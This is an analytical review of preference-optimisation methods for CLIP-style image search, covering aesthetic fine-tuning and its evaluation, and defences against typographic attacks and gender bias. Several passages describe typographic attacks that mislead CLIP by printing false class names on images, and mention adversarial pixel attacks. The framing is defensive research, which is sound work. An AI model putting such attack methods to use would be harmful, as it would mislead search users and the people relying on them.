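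### How much of this is new?

Preference alignment for retrieval is arguably mostly learning to rank. Training with the DPO loss for embeddings is supervised learning on ordered pairs, with no exploration, sequence of decisions or explicit reward. Researchers have trained search engines this way since at least 2005. When the preferred item is the labelled target and the rejected one is a similar wrong item, the pair is a right answer with a hard negative. *COS-DPO* (2024) notes that ListNet, a learning-to-rank loss, is equivalent to the DPO loss when applied to pairs with one item marked right and the other wrong.

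The case for something new rests on the reference model. *Follow the Winners* (2026) observes that standard listwise learning to rank has no KL penalty for moving away from a reference policy. What this penalty contributes becomes clear when judges disagree. Suppose a share $p$ of them prefer picture $y_w$ to $y_l$. The average DPO loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals $p$, which happens at

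$$g_\theta=g_{\text{ref}}+\frac{\tau}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The ideal gap between two images' scores is their gap before preference training plus an amount that depends on how strongly people prefer one image. RankNet leaves out the earlier gap, so its ideal gap depends only on the preference.

If 73% of judges find one picture more attractive than another and $\beta/\tau=10$, DPO aims to raise the preferred picture's score by 0.1 relative to the other's. If the preferred picture started 0.02 behind, it should end up 0.08 ahead. If it started 0.15 behind because it fits the query much worse, it should still be 0.05 behind after training. RankNet would put it ahead in both cases.

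This is an advantage if the judges were asked only about looks, because the reference model then preserves the relevance that their answers leave out. If they were asked how well the picture fits the query, as the model in MAPLE is, their answers already cover relevance, and the old gap may only preserve old mistakes. That is a good reason to drop the reference model in MAPLE, in addition to saving memory. Zhang and colleagues needed a reference model more, because their rankings partly reflect looks, but with their choice of policy and $\beta$ it had almost no effect.

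The formula also assumes that the data record the disagreement. If each pair has only one judgment, as in most of these datasets, training can keep widening the gap, and how much of the original ranking remains depends on when training stops.

RLHF's clear contribution to image search is a supply of models that can judge results, which changes the training data more than the loss. Relevance labels usually record which item matches a query. Reward models and generative vision-language models can compare two items that both match, and can do this for thousands of queries without new human labels.

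### Items outside the pairs

The cancellation that reduces the compute DPO needs also leaves the similarities of only two items in the loss, so no other item in the database gets a direct training signal. Zhang and colleagues build their pairs from 25 images per query, out of 75 million.

Training on one pair also changes the query's similarity to other pictures, because all the similarities depend on the same networks and moving the query's embedding affects every one of them. In the worked example, a third picture might rise from 0.24 to 0.29 at the same time. It would then rank above both pictures in the pair, but the loss would still be 0.554. The full RLHF objective would reflect this change, since its KL penalty covers the whole list.

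*Zero Shot Composed Image Retrieval* (Kakarla and Bulusu Venkata, 2025) may be an example of this problem. Its pairwise loss, used without a reference model or a second loss, settled at about 0.55 while recall stayed near chance. However, the paper contains inconsistencies that make a simple error just as plausible.

Afzali and colleagues deal with the missing signal by adding a KL penalty on a separate set of ordinary images, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{reg}}$:

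$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{reg}}}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

This penalty compares the probabilities of all the captions on the list, so it needs the sums that cancelled before.

Another reason given for the penalty is a theorem that DPO lowers the probability of the rejected item faster than it raises that of the preferred one. The theorem assumes that training can adjust the two probabilities separately. Training a dual encoder adjusts similarities instead, and the gradients of the DPO loss with respect to the two similarities are equal in size and opposite in sign. Both similarities can still fall, because the loss depends only on the difference between them.

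Zhang and colleagues, Lu and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues add a contrastive loss instead. This gives every other item in the batch a signal and is cheap to compute. In MAPLE, a single setting $\lambda$ divides the influence between the two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}$$

A contrastive loss helps keep pictures matched to texts, but it doesn't account for taste. It can push the third picture in the example back down if the picture shows a dog. But a badly lit sofa still matches the query, so neither loss trains the model to rank it lower. Correcting this requires running the query on the updated model, having the judge compare the new top-ranked pictures, and training again on the resulting pairs.

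## Can an image search model learn to prefer attractive pictures?

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues trained three retrieval models to prefer attractive pictures. They describe their study as the first to align text-to-image retrieval with human intentions. On their own test, the training made all three models more likely to match people's judgments about which search results look better. But much simpler changes, such as repeating the query, produced a large part of the same gain.

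The researchers, from Microsoft and three Chinese universities, divide beauty into two parts. Visual appeal includes resolution, saturation, symmetry and exposure, which a neural network can largely learn from examples. "Understanding of beauty" covers composition, style, symbolism and cultural context, which they argue takes reasoning. They therefore use a language model that rewrites queries and an aesthetic model that scores pictures to build their training data. They want to train a retrieval model to do both jobs in a single search.

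### Eight million pairs without a human label

GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI language model, wrote 80,000 queries with the same mix of topics as real ones, so the researchers did not have to train on anyone's actual searches. A language model then expanded each query into a list of objects, visual details and stylistic elements. For the sofa query, the list begins "Sleek modern sofa with clean lines, minimalist design, and neutral color palette". The pretrained retrieval model searched 75 million pictures with the expanded query and kept the top 400, and an aesthetic scorer rated each one.

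To turn these results into preference pairs, Zhang and colleagues take every tenth picture from roughly the first 250, which gives them 25. They fill a five-by-five grid row by row in search order, so the top row holds the five that best match the rewritten query and the bottom row the five that match it least. They then sort each row by the scorer's rating, with the highest on the left.

A picture counts as preferred to everything on its right, because the scorer rated it higher, and to everything below it in the same column, because it comes from a row that ranked higher in the search. Five pictures form ten pairs, so the rows and columns together give

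$$5\binom{5}{2}+5\binom{5}{2}=50+50=100$$

pairs per query, or eight million in all. The gaps of ten places make the pictures different enough to learn from. With gaps of five, the model's agreement with people about attractiveness was about three points lower.

Zhang and colleagues call the preferences AI feedback. The order along the rows comes from a scorer built around the LAION aesthetic predictor, which was trained on people's ratings, so it reflects human taste indirectly. The order down the columns comes from the retrieval model's search. The researchers point out that a company could add click rates to the scoring, which would turn the method into RLHF, but they didn't.

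Fine-tuning combines the researchers' raw-cosine version of the DPO loss with the contrastive loss from pretraining, weighted equally. Each preference pair is assigned to the original short query, so the model has to learn to rank pictures for "An IG style pic of sofa" the way it ranked them for the long description before fine-tuning. The run takes about 650 steps of 128 queries each, roughly one pass through the data. It needed four GPUs, compared with 256 for pretraining the researchers' own model.

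All 25 pictures in a grid come from searching with the rewritten query. No pair compares one of them with a drab picture that the original query would have found, so the model never directly learns to rank its own bad results lower.

### Thirty people per comparison

Existing tests weren't suitable for measuring the effect, because recall doesn't measure how pictures look and the usual aesthetic datasets rate single photographs without a query. Zhang and colleagues built a test set called Human Preference of Image Retrieval (HPIR), which has 150 queries written by a language model. For each query, they gathered ten pictures from several search engines and divided them into two groups of five. Labellers, mostly university students, chose which group matched the query more accurately and which looked better. Each comparison has 30 labels.

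The majority's choice is the right answer, and its weight depends on how large the majority was. If $N_q$ of the 30 people chose the winning group for query $q$, the weight is

$$w_q=\frac{2N_q}{30}-1$$

which is 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous choice. A 24-to-6 majority has a weight of 0.6 and counts nine times as much as a 16-to-14 majority. The model's choice is the group with the higher average similarity to the query, and its score is

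$$M=\frac{\sum_q w_q\,\mathbf{1}[\text{the model chooses the majority's group}]}{\sum_q w_q}$$

Random guessing would score 50%. Most comparisons have weights below 0.5, meaning fewer than three-quarters of the labellers agreed. Five human experts who took their time scored 82.5% on aesthetics.

The test shows which of two ready-made result pages a model favours. It doesn't show whether the model can find good pictures among millions, so Zhang and colleagues advise using it only to compare models that search about equally well.

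They fine-tuned their own model, OpenAI's CLIP, and DataComp, a CLIP-like model trained on more than a billion public image-text pairs. The table gives each model's HPIR score as a percentage.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Aesthetics before | Aesthetics after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 68.1 | 73.1 | 62.1 | 71.7 |
| DataComp | 71.8 | 74.4 | 62.7 | 71.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues' model | 66.2 | 71.7 | 59.4 | 67.6 |

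Agreement about aesthetics rose by eight to ten points in every case. The researchers give no error bars because, they say, each experiment takes several days. With 150 queries, a single score has a standard error of about four points, or slightly more after accounting for the unequal weights. Three gains of this size are unlikely to be due to chance, although they aren't independent, since all three come from the same queries. Differences of two or three points between models or settings mean very little.

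### What produced the gain?

The contrastive loss may be one source of CLIP's improvement, because it used the pretraining data from the researchers' own model, which were new to CLIP. These data include 200 million pairs that the researchers had collected themselves, the DataComp pairs, and the labelled photographs of ImageNet-22k. After fine-tuning, CLIP's accuracy at recognising ImageNet's object categories rose from 76.2% to 79.4%, probably because of the added data and not the pairs about attractiveness. Zhang and colleagues didn't fine-tune CLIP with the contrastive loss alone, which would have been the obvious control.

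Two of the researchers' other results suggest that the extra data may explain much of CLIP's gain in accuracy, but probably little of its gain in aesthetics. The DataComp model, which learned from much of the same data without any preference training, scores 71.8% on accuracy, close to the 73.1% of fine-tuned CLIP. On aesthetics it scores 62.7%, hardly more than plain CLIP. The researchers' own model had already been trained on all the data and still gained 8.2 points on aesthetics.

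HPIR's human labels also had some influence on training, so the reported scores are probably a little too high. Zhang and colleagues tried adding each of three aesthetic models to CLIP's similarity with various weights, and kept the combination that did best on HPIR. They used it to order the rows of the training grids, then tested the trained models on the same 150 queries. They also compared grid shapes and gaps on HPIR.

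This leak can't explain most of the gain, because the model improves almost as much when the scorer isn't used. In one variant, the grid had 15 rows of one picture each, so there was nothing to sort within a row and every preference came from the search order for the rewritten query. Aesthetic agreement still reached 66.5%, compared with 67.6% for the five-by-five grid. Another variant, with a single row of 15 pictures sorted by the scorer, reached 67.5% agreement, but its accuracy was 68.1% instead of 71.7%.

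Either source of preferences alone gives nearly all the aesthetic gain. Using both adds about one point at most, which is well within the noise. The result with single-picture rows is more surprising because the training pairs contained no aesthetic ratings. The model became better at predicting which pictures people find attractive only by learning to imitate the search results for a longer, more descriptive query.

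The scorer also does well without any training of the retrieval model. Zhang and colleagues added the LAION predictor's scaled rating, with a weight of 1.25, to CLIP's similarity. This combined score reached 68.0% on aesthetics and 72.6% on accuracy, slightly better than their own model after fine-tuning. Fine-tuned CLIP beat the combined score by 3.7 points on aesthetics, and the true gap may be larger because they chose the weight on the same queries they used for testing.

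A sum like this doesn't even need a second stage. A search engine can attach each picture's rating $a(y)$, which is the same for every query, to the end of its embedding $u$. With the weight $w$ at the end of the query's embedding $v$, a single multiplication gives the combined score:

$$(u,\,a(y))\cdot(v,\,w)=u\cdot v+w\,a(y)$$

The search then looks for the largest product instead of the smallest angle, which common search software can do. This would avoid the delay and upkeep of a reranker, as Zhang and colleagues wanted, without fine-tuning, but they didn't test it as a search system. Its weak point is the choice of $w$. If the weight is too large, a beautiful picture of a dog will outrank a plain picture of a sofa in a search for sofas. HPIR is a poor guide to the right value because all its pictures are already search results for the query.

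### Rewriting the query, or just repeating it

If the fine-tuned model mainly imitates searches with rewritten queries, one could instead skip the fine-tuning and rewrite the query at search time. Zhang and colleagues tested several ways of rewriting queries on their own model before fine-tuning it. For every method except repeating the query, they asked GPT-3.5-turbo for about 50 words. The right-hand column gives the LAION predictor's average rating of the top five results.

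| Query | HPIR accuracy (%) | HPIR aesthetics (%) | LAION rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.2 | 59.4 | 4.80 |
| Repeated word for word | 68.0 | 65.7 | 4.95 |
| Reworded several times, no new details | 68.3 | 67.9 | 4.99 |
| Visual details added | 65.3 | 68.2 | 5.07 |
| Keywords with descriptions | 69.2 | 69.9 | 5.01 |
| List of details and stylistic elements | 69.0 | 72.4 | 5.08 |

The list, which is also the format used to build the training data, raises aesthetic agreement by 13 points, compared with eight for fine-tuning the same model. Rewriting is therefore more effective, but it requires running a language model for every search, while fine-tuning adds no computation to a search.

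Repeating the text of a query, such as writing "Nice daily street" ten times in a single query, raised aesthetic agreement from 59.4% to 65.7%. This is about three-quarters of the gain from fine-tuning, which is odd because repetition adds no information.

They suggest that the pretraining data is the cause. On the web, well-made or meaningful pictures may tend to have longer captions, and a model trained on such pairs would place long texts closer to good pictures, regardless of the texts' content. This is plausible, but they offer it only as a possibility and didn't measure whether longer captions in their data go with better pictures. If they are right, part of the benefit of rewriting comes from the added length rather than from anything a language model has learned about beauty. The list of details still scores almost seven points higher than repetition, so the added content probably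 matters too.

Rewriting a query can also clarify its meaning. Even after fine-tuning, the model sometimes confused "super virus" with computer viruses and "a room in the style of abstract paintings" with a room that has abstract paintings in it. A description of the intended picture corrects such mistakes. But the language model can also add something the user didn't ask for. About 90% of the pictures that a CLIP-based search returned for "nurse" showed women. After rewriting, nearly all did, because the new text described a female nurse. Zhang and colleagues note that the bias is at least visible in the rewritten text, where a filter can catch it. A model fine-tuned to imitate the rewritten search produces no such text, and the researchers didn't check whether theirs had picked up the bias.

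Embellishing a prompt can also draw attention away from its subject. *POET* (2025) trains a language model to rewrite prompts for image generators. When its reward included aesthetics, the score for attractiveness rose from 0.476 to 0.818, but the score for matching the prompt fell from 0.561 to 0.424. The rewritten prompts often added objects and ornaments that competed with the main subject. Rewriting didn't clearly reduce accuracy on HPIR, but a search engine can only return images from a fixed collection, which limits how far an elaborate query can shift the results away from the intended subject.

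### A judge that prefers the top row

To compare complete search systems, Zhang and colleagues needed judgements of new result pages, and they got most of these from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that takes images and text as input. They gave it the query and a single picture with two rows, each showing one system's top five results. They instructed it to pick the better row separately for accuracy, attractiveness and variety, with no ties allowed.

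When the rows are about equally good, GPT-4V tends to choose the upper one. The researchers therefore ask it twice, with the rows swapped the second time. A system wins only if GPT-4V chooses its row both times. If the two answers conflict, the researchers record the systems as "similar" for that query.

On the HPIR pictures, a single answer from GPT-4V agreed with the human majority about aesthetics 64.5% of the time, compared with 82.5% for human experts. With the swap, GPT-4V scored 86.7% and the experts 85.0%, but these figures leave out every query on which the two answers conflicted. Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4V's judgements are comparable to those of people, though the scores are close only when those queries are left out. The researchers also chose this set of instructions from three candidates because it did best on HPIR.

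GPT-4V is thus a good judge when the difference is clear, but inconsistent when it isn't. That makes it usable for comparing systems over many queries, as long as undecided queries count for neither system.

### Win rates against other search systems

The main results of the paper do count them in favour of one side. With $W$ wins, $S$ similar results and $L$ losses, Zhang and colleagues define two measures:

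$$R_{\text{win}}=\frac{W}{W+L},\qquad R_{\text{win\&similar}}=\frac{W+S}{W+S+L}$$

They report the second in the main text, arguing that it reflects how users choose between products, and the first in the appendix. If two systems returned identical pages for every query, each would have a win-and-similar rate of 100%, so a rate above 50% doesn't mean that a system is better.

The table compares the fine-tuned model with six other systems on 150 queries, with GPT-4V as the judge. All columns except the last concern aesthetics.

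| Rival | Wins | Similar | Losses | Win and similar (%) | Win rate (%) | Accuracy win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model before fine-tuning | 52 | 66 | 32 | 78.7 | 61.9 | 56.3 |
| CLIP | 62 | 54 | 34 | 77.3 | 64.6 | 64.5 |
| DataComp | 53 | 48 | 49 | 67.3 | 52.0 | 57.4 |
| Two-stage system | 43 | 62 | 45 | 70.0 | 48.9 | 53.4 |
| Bing | 38 | 48 | 64 | 57.3 | 37.3 | 29.3 |
| Getty | 34 | 60 | 56 | 62.7 | 37.8 | 45.1 |

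Fine-tuning clearly helped the model, which beat its earlier version in 62% of the decided comparisons on the same 15 million pictures. But its results were no more attractive than those of the untuned DataComp model, which the researchers say had a larger training budget. They left the fine-tuned versions of CLIP and DataComp out of these comparisons, although both did better on HPIR than the researchers' own model.

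The most important comparison is with the two-stage system, because the training was meant to make that system unnecessary. The two-stage system combines the model before fine-tuning with a reranker, and it searched the same eight million pictures as the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model's 70.0% in the main text does not show that it is better, because the two-stage system scores 71.3% by the same measure. The aesthetic win rate of 48.9% describes the result better, since it shows that the two are about equal. With only 88 decided queries, the true rate could be anywhere from about 38% to 59%.

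Matching the two-stage system would still be useful, because the second stage would no longer be needed. But the two-stage system in this test searched with the original queries, while the system that produced the training data rewrote the queries and then reranked the results. Zhang and colleagues don't report how the fine-tuned model compares with the system that produced its training data.

The fine-tuned model lost to both Bing and Getty on aesthetics, and to Bing by a wide margin on accuracy. Both comparisons also used query rewriting, so the model wasn't working as a single stage. It's hard to compare the ranking models from these results because the collections differ so much. Bing searches the web and Getty searches a large library of stock photographs, while the researchers' model searched eight million pictures.

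Human labellers repeated four of the comparisons. On aesthetics, the fine-tuned model had 55 wins, 57 similar results and 38 losses against its earlier version, a win rate of 59.1%. Against Getty, it had 38 wins and 58 losses, or 39.6% (the paper prints 36.5%, which doesn't match its counts). These totals are close to GPT-4V's, which supports using GPT-4V for such comparisons. For Bing and the two-stage system, the researchers published only the human win-and-similar rates for aesthetics, 56.6% and 71.4%, which aren't enough to calculate the win rates without the number of similar results.

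The comparison with the earlier version is the most direct evidence that people prefer the fine-tuned model's results, because it doesn't depend on HPIR's ready-made groups or on an AI judge. The lead of 55 to 38 is encouraging but not conclusive by itself, since a lead that large would occur by chance about one time in twelve if the two versions were equally good.

### Later work

No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment. In the conference's checklist, Zhang and colleagues wrote that they planned to release their code but would withhold the training data for privacy reasons. Kakarla and Bulusu Venkata's failed attempt to train CLIP with a DPO-style loss isn't a replication, because their pairs had nothing to do with attractiveness. They were working on composed image retrieval, where the query is a picture plus a description of what to change.

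The closest successor changes the query and leaves the retrieval model frozen. In *Seeing Through Words*, Lu, Jenni and colleagues (2026) train a small language model to complete short queries such as "a train" so that they retrieve better pictures. A captioning model first describes every picture in the collection. Each description then gets two labels, each low, medium or high, one based on the LAION aesthetic predictor's rating of the picture and the other on the cosine similarity between picture and description. The language model learns to write the description that goes with a given pair of labels.

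At search time, the user sets both labels and the model completes the query to match. On a collection of 2.4 million Flickr pictures, the model added "wires attached to it" to a query for a cell phone at the low setting. At the high setting, it described the phone as standing on a tripod in front of a waterfall in Yellowstone. Users can read the completed query before they search, and can ask for plain pictures.

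The test queries were the names of 80 kinds of object. Plain queries returned pictures with an average LAION rating of 4.74. With both labels set to high, the average rose to between 5.19 and 5.27, depending on the captioning model. GPT-4o, a much larger model that hadn't seen the collection, reached 5.06 when asked for the same thing. These gains are larger than they look, because ratings across the whole collection range only from about 2.8 to 7.0.

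The experiment also offers evidence on the puzzle of the repeated query. Lu and colleagues trained a second language model on the same descriptions but with random quality labels. Its completions were of the same general kind, and the average rating stayed between 4.76 and 4.91. A language model without any such training often added irrelevant words, and its completions gave ratings from 4.56 to 4.81, no better overall than the plain query. So making the query longer did little by itself here, and most of the gain came from words that describe the settings of attractive pictures. This suggests that the effect of length varies between models. It doesn't refute Zhang and colleagues' explanation, because the retrieval model was different and nobody repeated the query word for word.

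A simple reranker again did well on looks. Picking the highest-rated of the first ten results for the plain query gave an average rating of 5.31, compared with 5.24 for the trained model's completed query without reranking. But the reranked pictures matched less well, with a similarity of 0.341 against 0.387. When ten results were reranked for both the trained model and GPT-4o, their average ratings were almost the same, at 5.53 and 5.52, and the trained model still had the higher similarity.

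Lu and colleagues used no human judges. They scored the results with the same predictor that labelled the training data, and measured similarity with the same kind of model that ran the search. The experiment therefore shows that the method finds pictures the predictor rates highly, but not that people like them. The language model also needs training for each collection. When they used the model trained on Flickr pictures to search MSCOCO, the ratings still rose with the aesthetic label, but the similarity stayed low at every setting.

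Both studies use one predictor of average taste as the standard of attractiveness. *Position* (2025), which argues against a universal standard of beauty, used a later scorer, HPSv3, to compare clean generated images with professional photographs that are deliberately unattractive, for example in their lighting or composition. HPSv3 gave the clean images higher scores even when the prompt asked for the unattractive qualities. The examples from Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuned model have vivid backgrounds, rich textures and strong colour contrasts. These suit a search for a "grinning happy snowman", but would be unhelpful to someone looking for a bleak photograph of a street.

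## Can preference training correct misread text and gender bias in CLIP?

Afzali and colleagues used preference losses to address two faults in CLIP that have little to do with aesthetic taste. CLIP often identifies an object by the words written on it instead of by the object itself, and it links occupations to one gender. Their training made CLIP much less likely to misidentify an object because of written words. For gender bias, the only image search evidence they show is a single query.

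### A dog with "cat" written on it

If someone writes "cat" on a picture of a dog, CLIP tends to label the picture "cat". This is called a typographic attack. *Dyslexify* (2025) traces the weakness to CLIP's training on captions. An image search for cats would then return the dog, and a seller could exploit this by printing popular search terms on product photos. Newer models have the problem too. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a benchmark of 99 vision-language models in which typographic attacks lowered accuracy by 26% on average.

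Afzali and colleagues built preference pairs from the attack by printing the name of a different class on pictures with known labels. If a picture of a dog has "cat" printed on it, the query $x$ is that picture, the preferred caption $y_w$ is "an image of a dog", and the rejected caption $y_l$ is "an image of a cat". They trained CLIP's image network on these pairs with DPO, IPO and KTO separately, and added the KL penalty on clean pictures. For KTO, they split each pair into two examples, one with the desired caption and one with the undesired caption.

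The training pictures came from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet with 130,000 images. The researchers made the attacks with code from Azuma and Matsui (2023), who introduced a rival defence in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*. The code prints a wrong class name at a random place in the picture, in one of three fonts and one of eight colours.

The test sets cover other subjects, including pets, cars, flowers, aircraft, textures and satellite photos. To do well on them, the model has to ignore written words in general, not just the 100 class names from training.

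The table shows the percentage of pictures each method labelled correctly. The first two columns average the results over eight test sets, excluding ImageNet. The last column averages them over three sets of real photographs in which a misleading word is physically attached to an object.

| Method | Clean | Printed attacks | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 58.7 | 31.3 | 46.8 |
| Materzyńska and colleagues | 48.2 | 35.8 | 63.6 |
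| PAINT | 56.7 | 46.3 | 55.0 |
| Defense-Prefix | 57.9 | 40.6 | 64.5 |
| KTO | 57.1 | 51.7 | 66.3 |

An attack lowers plain CLIP's accuracy by 27 points, but the KTO model's by only about five. On clean pictures, the KTO model is on average 1.6 points less accurate than plain CLIP, although its accuracy on flowers is seven points lower.

Nearly half of KTO's 5.4-point lead over PAINT comes from EuroSAT, a set of satellite photos. Without EuroSAT, the lead shrinks to 3.4 points. Plain CLIP labels only 4.9% of the attacked EuroSAT pictures correctly, worse than guessing among the ten classes, while PAINT reaches 17.3% and KTO 36.9%. Afzali and colleagues also used one of the eight test sets, SUN397, to choose training settings, and ran every experiment with a single random seed.

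On ImageNet, the preference-trained models were tested on different pictures from the earlier methods, so only the comparison with plain CLIP is fair. KTO raised accuracy on attacked pictures from 33.2% to 50.4% but lowered it on clean ones from 54.2% to 53.2%. IPO lowered accuracy on clean pictures by more than six points.

IPO did best on the real photographs, with 67.5%. But two of the three collections are small, and on the smallest, with 110 photos, all three preference losses did worse than Defense-Prefix. IPO's score there, 59.38%, isn't possible with 110 photos but matches 57 out of 96, so the methods were probably not scored on exactly the same photos.

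The researchers also tested their method against tiny pixel changes designed to make CLIP choose a wrong caption. After training on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the model labelled 62.9% of attacked images correctly, and 21.9% when the changes could be twice as large. They give no figure for CLIP without this training or for another defence. All four percentages they report for this test correspond to whole numbers of images out of 256, the training batch size, so they may come from a single batch. *AdPO* later used preference optimisation against similar attacks on generative vision-language models, also by training only the image encoder.

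### Would ordinary supervised training do as well?

Every training picture has a known correct label, so one could simply train CLIP to predict it. The usual loss for this is cross-entropy, $-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$. With the text network frozen, it moves the image embedding in the direction

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\Big(T(y_w)-\sum_j\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x)\,T(y_j)\Big)\approx\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\tau}\big(T(y_w)-T(y_l)\big)$$

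The approximation holds when "dog" and "cat" share nearly all the probability, as they often will on an attacked picture. The embedding then moves in the same direction as with DPO, from the wrong caption towards the right one, and only the size of the update differs.

Suppose the attack succeeds and CLIP gives "cat" a probability of 99%. Cross-entropy starts with a weight of 0.99 and still has a weight of 0.5 when the two captions are equally likely. DPO with $\beta=1$, the setting Afzali and colleagues chose, starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.01 at that point. On a picture where the attack fails and CLIP gives "dog" 99%, cross-entropy starts at only 0.01, while DPO again starts at 0.5. This comparison gives no reason to expect DPO to be better at correcting CLIP's mistakes. KTO is even closer to supervised training, because its gradient for a desired caption points in the same direction as the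 cross-entropy gradient, whatever the other captions' probabilities are.

PAINT is the closest thing to a supervised baseline in the results. For their comparison, Azuma and Matsui fine-tuned CLIP's image network on attacked pictures from ImageNet-100, then blended 35% of the new weights with 65% of the original ones. KTO beats PAINT on attacked pictures and, slightly, on clean ones. But Afzali and colleagues also added a KL penalty on clean pictures and averaged their model's weights over training, so we can't attribute the lead to the preference loss alone.

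The KL penalty works with supervised training too. Defense-Prefix leaves CLIP unchanged and learns one artificial word to put before the class name in a caption. It trains this word with cross-entropy on attacked pictures and a KL penalty on clean ones. Azuma and Matsui found that accuracy on clean pictures fell from 60.9% to 55.4% without the penalty.

The paper by Afzali and colleagues lacks a test of cross-entropy with the same penalty and weight averaging as their own losses. They compare their losses with cross-entropy only by how far the model's outputs move from the original, not by accuracy.

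Some direct evidence for preference losses comes from another kind of image classifier. Penaloza (2025), in *Preference Optimization for Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied models that identify human-readable concepts in a picture and then use those concepts to classify it. A loss based on DPO beat binary cross-entropy on three datasets, with and without added label errors. The main argument for the DPO-based loss is that it is less sensitive to wrong labels. That matters less for typographic attacks, because the researchers print the false word themselves and know which caption is wrong.

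Defense-Prefix is practical for a search engine because the stored image embeddings stay valid. However, it puts a learned word before the class name, and a free-form query may not contain an obvious class name.

### A dial for written text

In a second version of the experiment, Afzali and colleagues left both networks alone and trained a single matrix $W$ that multiplies the image and text embeddings. Any matrix amounts to a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular directions, and another rotation. The stretch factors are its singular values. Call them $a_i$ and the directions $v_i$. The last rotation affects images and texts equally and cancels out, which leaves

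$$I(x)^{\top}W^{\top}W\,T(y)=\sum_i a_i^2\,\big(v_i\cdot I(x)\big)\big(v_i\cdot T(y)\big)$$

A singular value above 1 increases its direction's weight in the similarity, and one below 1 decreases it. After training, the researchers replace each singular value $a_i$ with $a_i^t$. Setting $t=1$ gives the trained model, and $t=0$ restores the original CLIP because every singular value becomes 1. Negative values of $t$ exaggerate what the training suppressed. For example, a direction with $a_i=0.9$ has a weight of $0.9^2=0.81$ at $t=1$ and $0.9^{-2}\approx1.23$ at $t=-1$.

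Raising $t$ from −2 to 1.2, which required no further training, made the model name the object more often and the written word less often. Values that improved reading worsened object recognition.

An adjustable control like this would suit image search, because people looking for a book cover or a protest sign want the text in the image to affect the results. The formula also shows that a search engine could multiply only the query's embedding by $W^{\top}W$ and leave the stored image embeddings unchanged, apart from a small correction for their length. Afzali and colleagues didn't test this.

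### Reversing gender to find a neutral point

The gender experiment uses the same kind of matrix. It trains on 24,000 pictures of men and women in various activities and occupations. For a picture of a man working, the preferred caption says that a woman is working, and the rejected caption says that a man is working. A penalty on captions about "the person" preserves the model's ability to recognise the activity.

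Training therefore deliberately teaches the model to get gender wrong. As $t$ rises from 0 to 1, its gender answers go from mostly right to mostly reversed, while its recognition of activities stays stable. At an intermediate value, $t^*$, the model is equally likely to choose either gender, and the researchers call it neutral.

It may seem odd that stretching can reverse an answer, since the weights $a_i^2$ are never negative. A made-up example with two directions shows how it works. Suppose a man's picture differs from a woman's by 1 in both directions, while the "man" caption differs from the "woman" caption by 1 in the first and −0.9 in the second. Multiplying the differences and adding them up gives

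$$a_1^2\cdot 1\cdot 1+a_2^2\cdot 1\cdot(-0.9)$$

With both weights at 1, the total is 0.1, so men's pictures match the "man" caption better than women's pictures do. Lowering the first weight to 0.8 makes the total −0.1, so women's pictures match it better. At 0.9 the total is zero, and both match equally well.

In this example, the neutral model still has its information about gender, but the effects in the two directions cancel for this pair of captions. They may not cancel for captions worded differently. Where they do, the model can no longer distinguish men from women, which is a problem if someone searches for "a female police officer".

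Afzali and colleagues tested the effect on search with the query "an image of a police". The top ten results showed two women and eight men with the original CLIP, five of each with the neutral model, and six women and four men with the reversed model. The reversal was only partial, since a full one would have given eight women and two men. Training used pictures as queries and captions as results, so the example shows that the change carries over to searching for pictures with text.

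One search can show that a method can change the results, but not that it makes search fairer. The researchers ran queries for various occupations but published only the results of this one. Their conclusion also mentions race, but they report no experiment on it.

Studies of fairness in retrieval normally use many queries. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) rewrites captions of 1,000 Flickr30K pictures to be gender-neutral, runs them as queries, and measures how far the top 100 results depart from the make-up of the collection:

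$$\text{Skew}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\max_a\left|\log\frac{\hat p_a(q)}{p_a}\right|$$

Here $p_a$ is the share of group $a$ in the dataset and $\hat p_a(q)$ is its share of the results for query $q$. A skew of zero means the two shares match for every query. *A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks* (2024) uses nearly the same test and also reports recall, which would show whether balancing the results makes them less relevant.

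Whether the change in the police search results reduces skew depends on $p_a$. If half the people in the collection are women, going from two women to five lowers the skew from 0.92 to 0. If only a fifth are women, the same change raises it from 0 to 0.92. Someone has to decide whether results should match the collection, the profession or an even split, because a preference loss can't determine which target is right.

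### Who preferred these answers?

Afzali and colleagues write in their appendix that they designed the preferences themselves and used no human-curated ones, but L3S (2025), the research centre where several of them work, describes the method in *Making AI Vision Systems Fairer and More Robust* as "learning from human preferences".

For typographic attacks, the preferred caption is the correct label. Most people would presumably agree with it, so little is lost by not asking them. The preferred captions in the gender pairs, however, are false. The researchers use these pairs to find directions related to gender, and introduce their goal of a balance between men and women only when they choose $t^*$.

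### Later work on unsafe and biased results

Few later studies use preference losses to make image search safer or fairer, and the closest ones take their preferences from datasets or formulas instead of people. *SafeR-CLIP* (Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues, 2025) trains CLIP to match unsafe pictures and texts with safe ones. Part of its loss is RankNet's pairwise logistic loss, though the paper presents it as a contrastive loss with a single wrong answer. For an unsafe picture, a safe caption is preferred and an unsafe caption is rejected. The unsafe examples come from a dataset that pairs ordinary pictures and captions with generated unsafe versions.

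Some of these pairs match badly. One pairs a caption about a gun on a table next to a child with a safe caption about a cake on a table next to fruit. Yousaf and colleagues instead use the safe caption closest in meaning, which is about a child sitting at a table with food. An earlier method, Safe-CLIP, lowered accuracy on ordinary classification by about 22%, and theirs recovers up to 8%. They changed both the loss and the pairs, so the 8% figure alone doesn't show how much the preference-style loss contributed.

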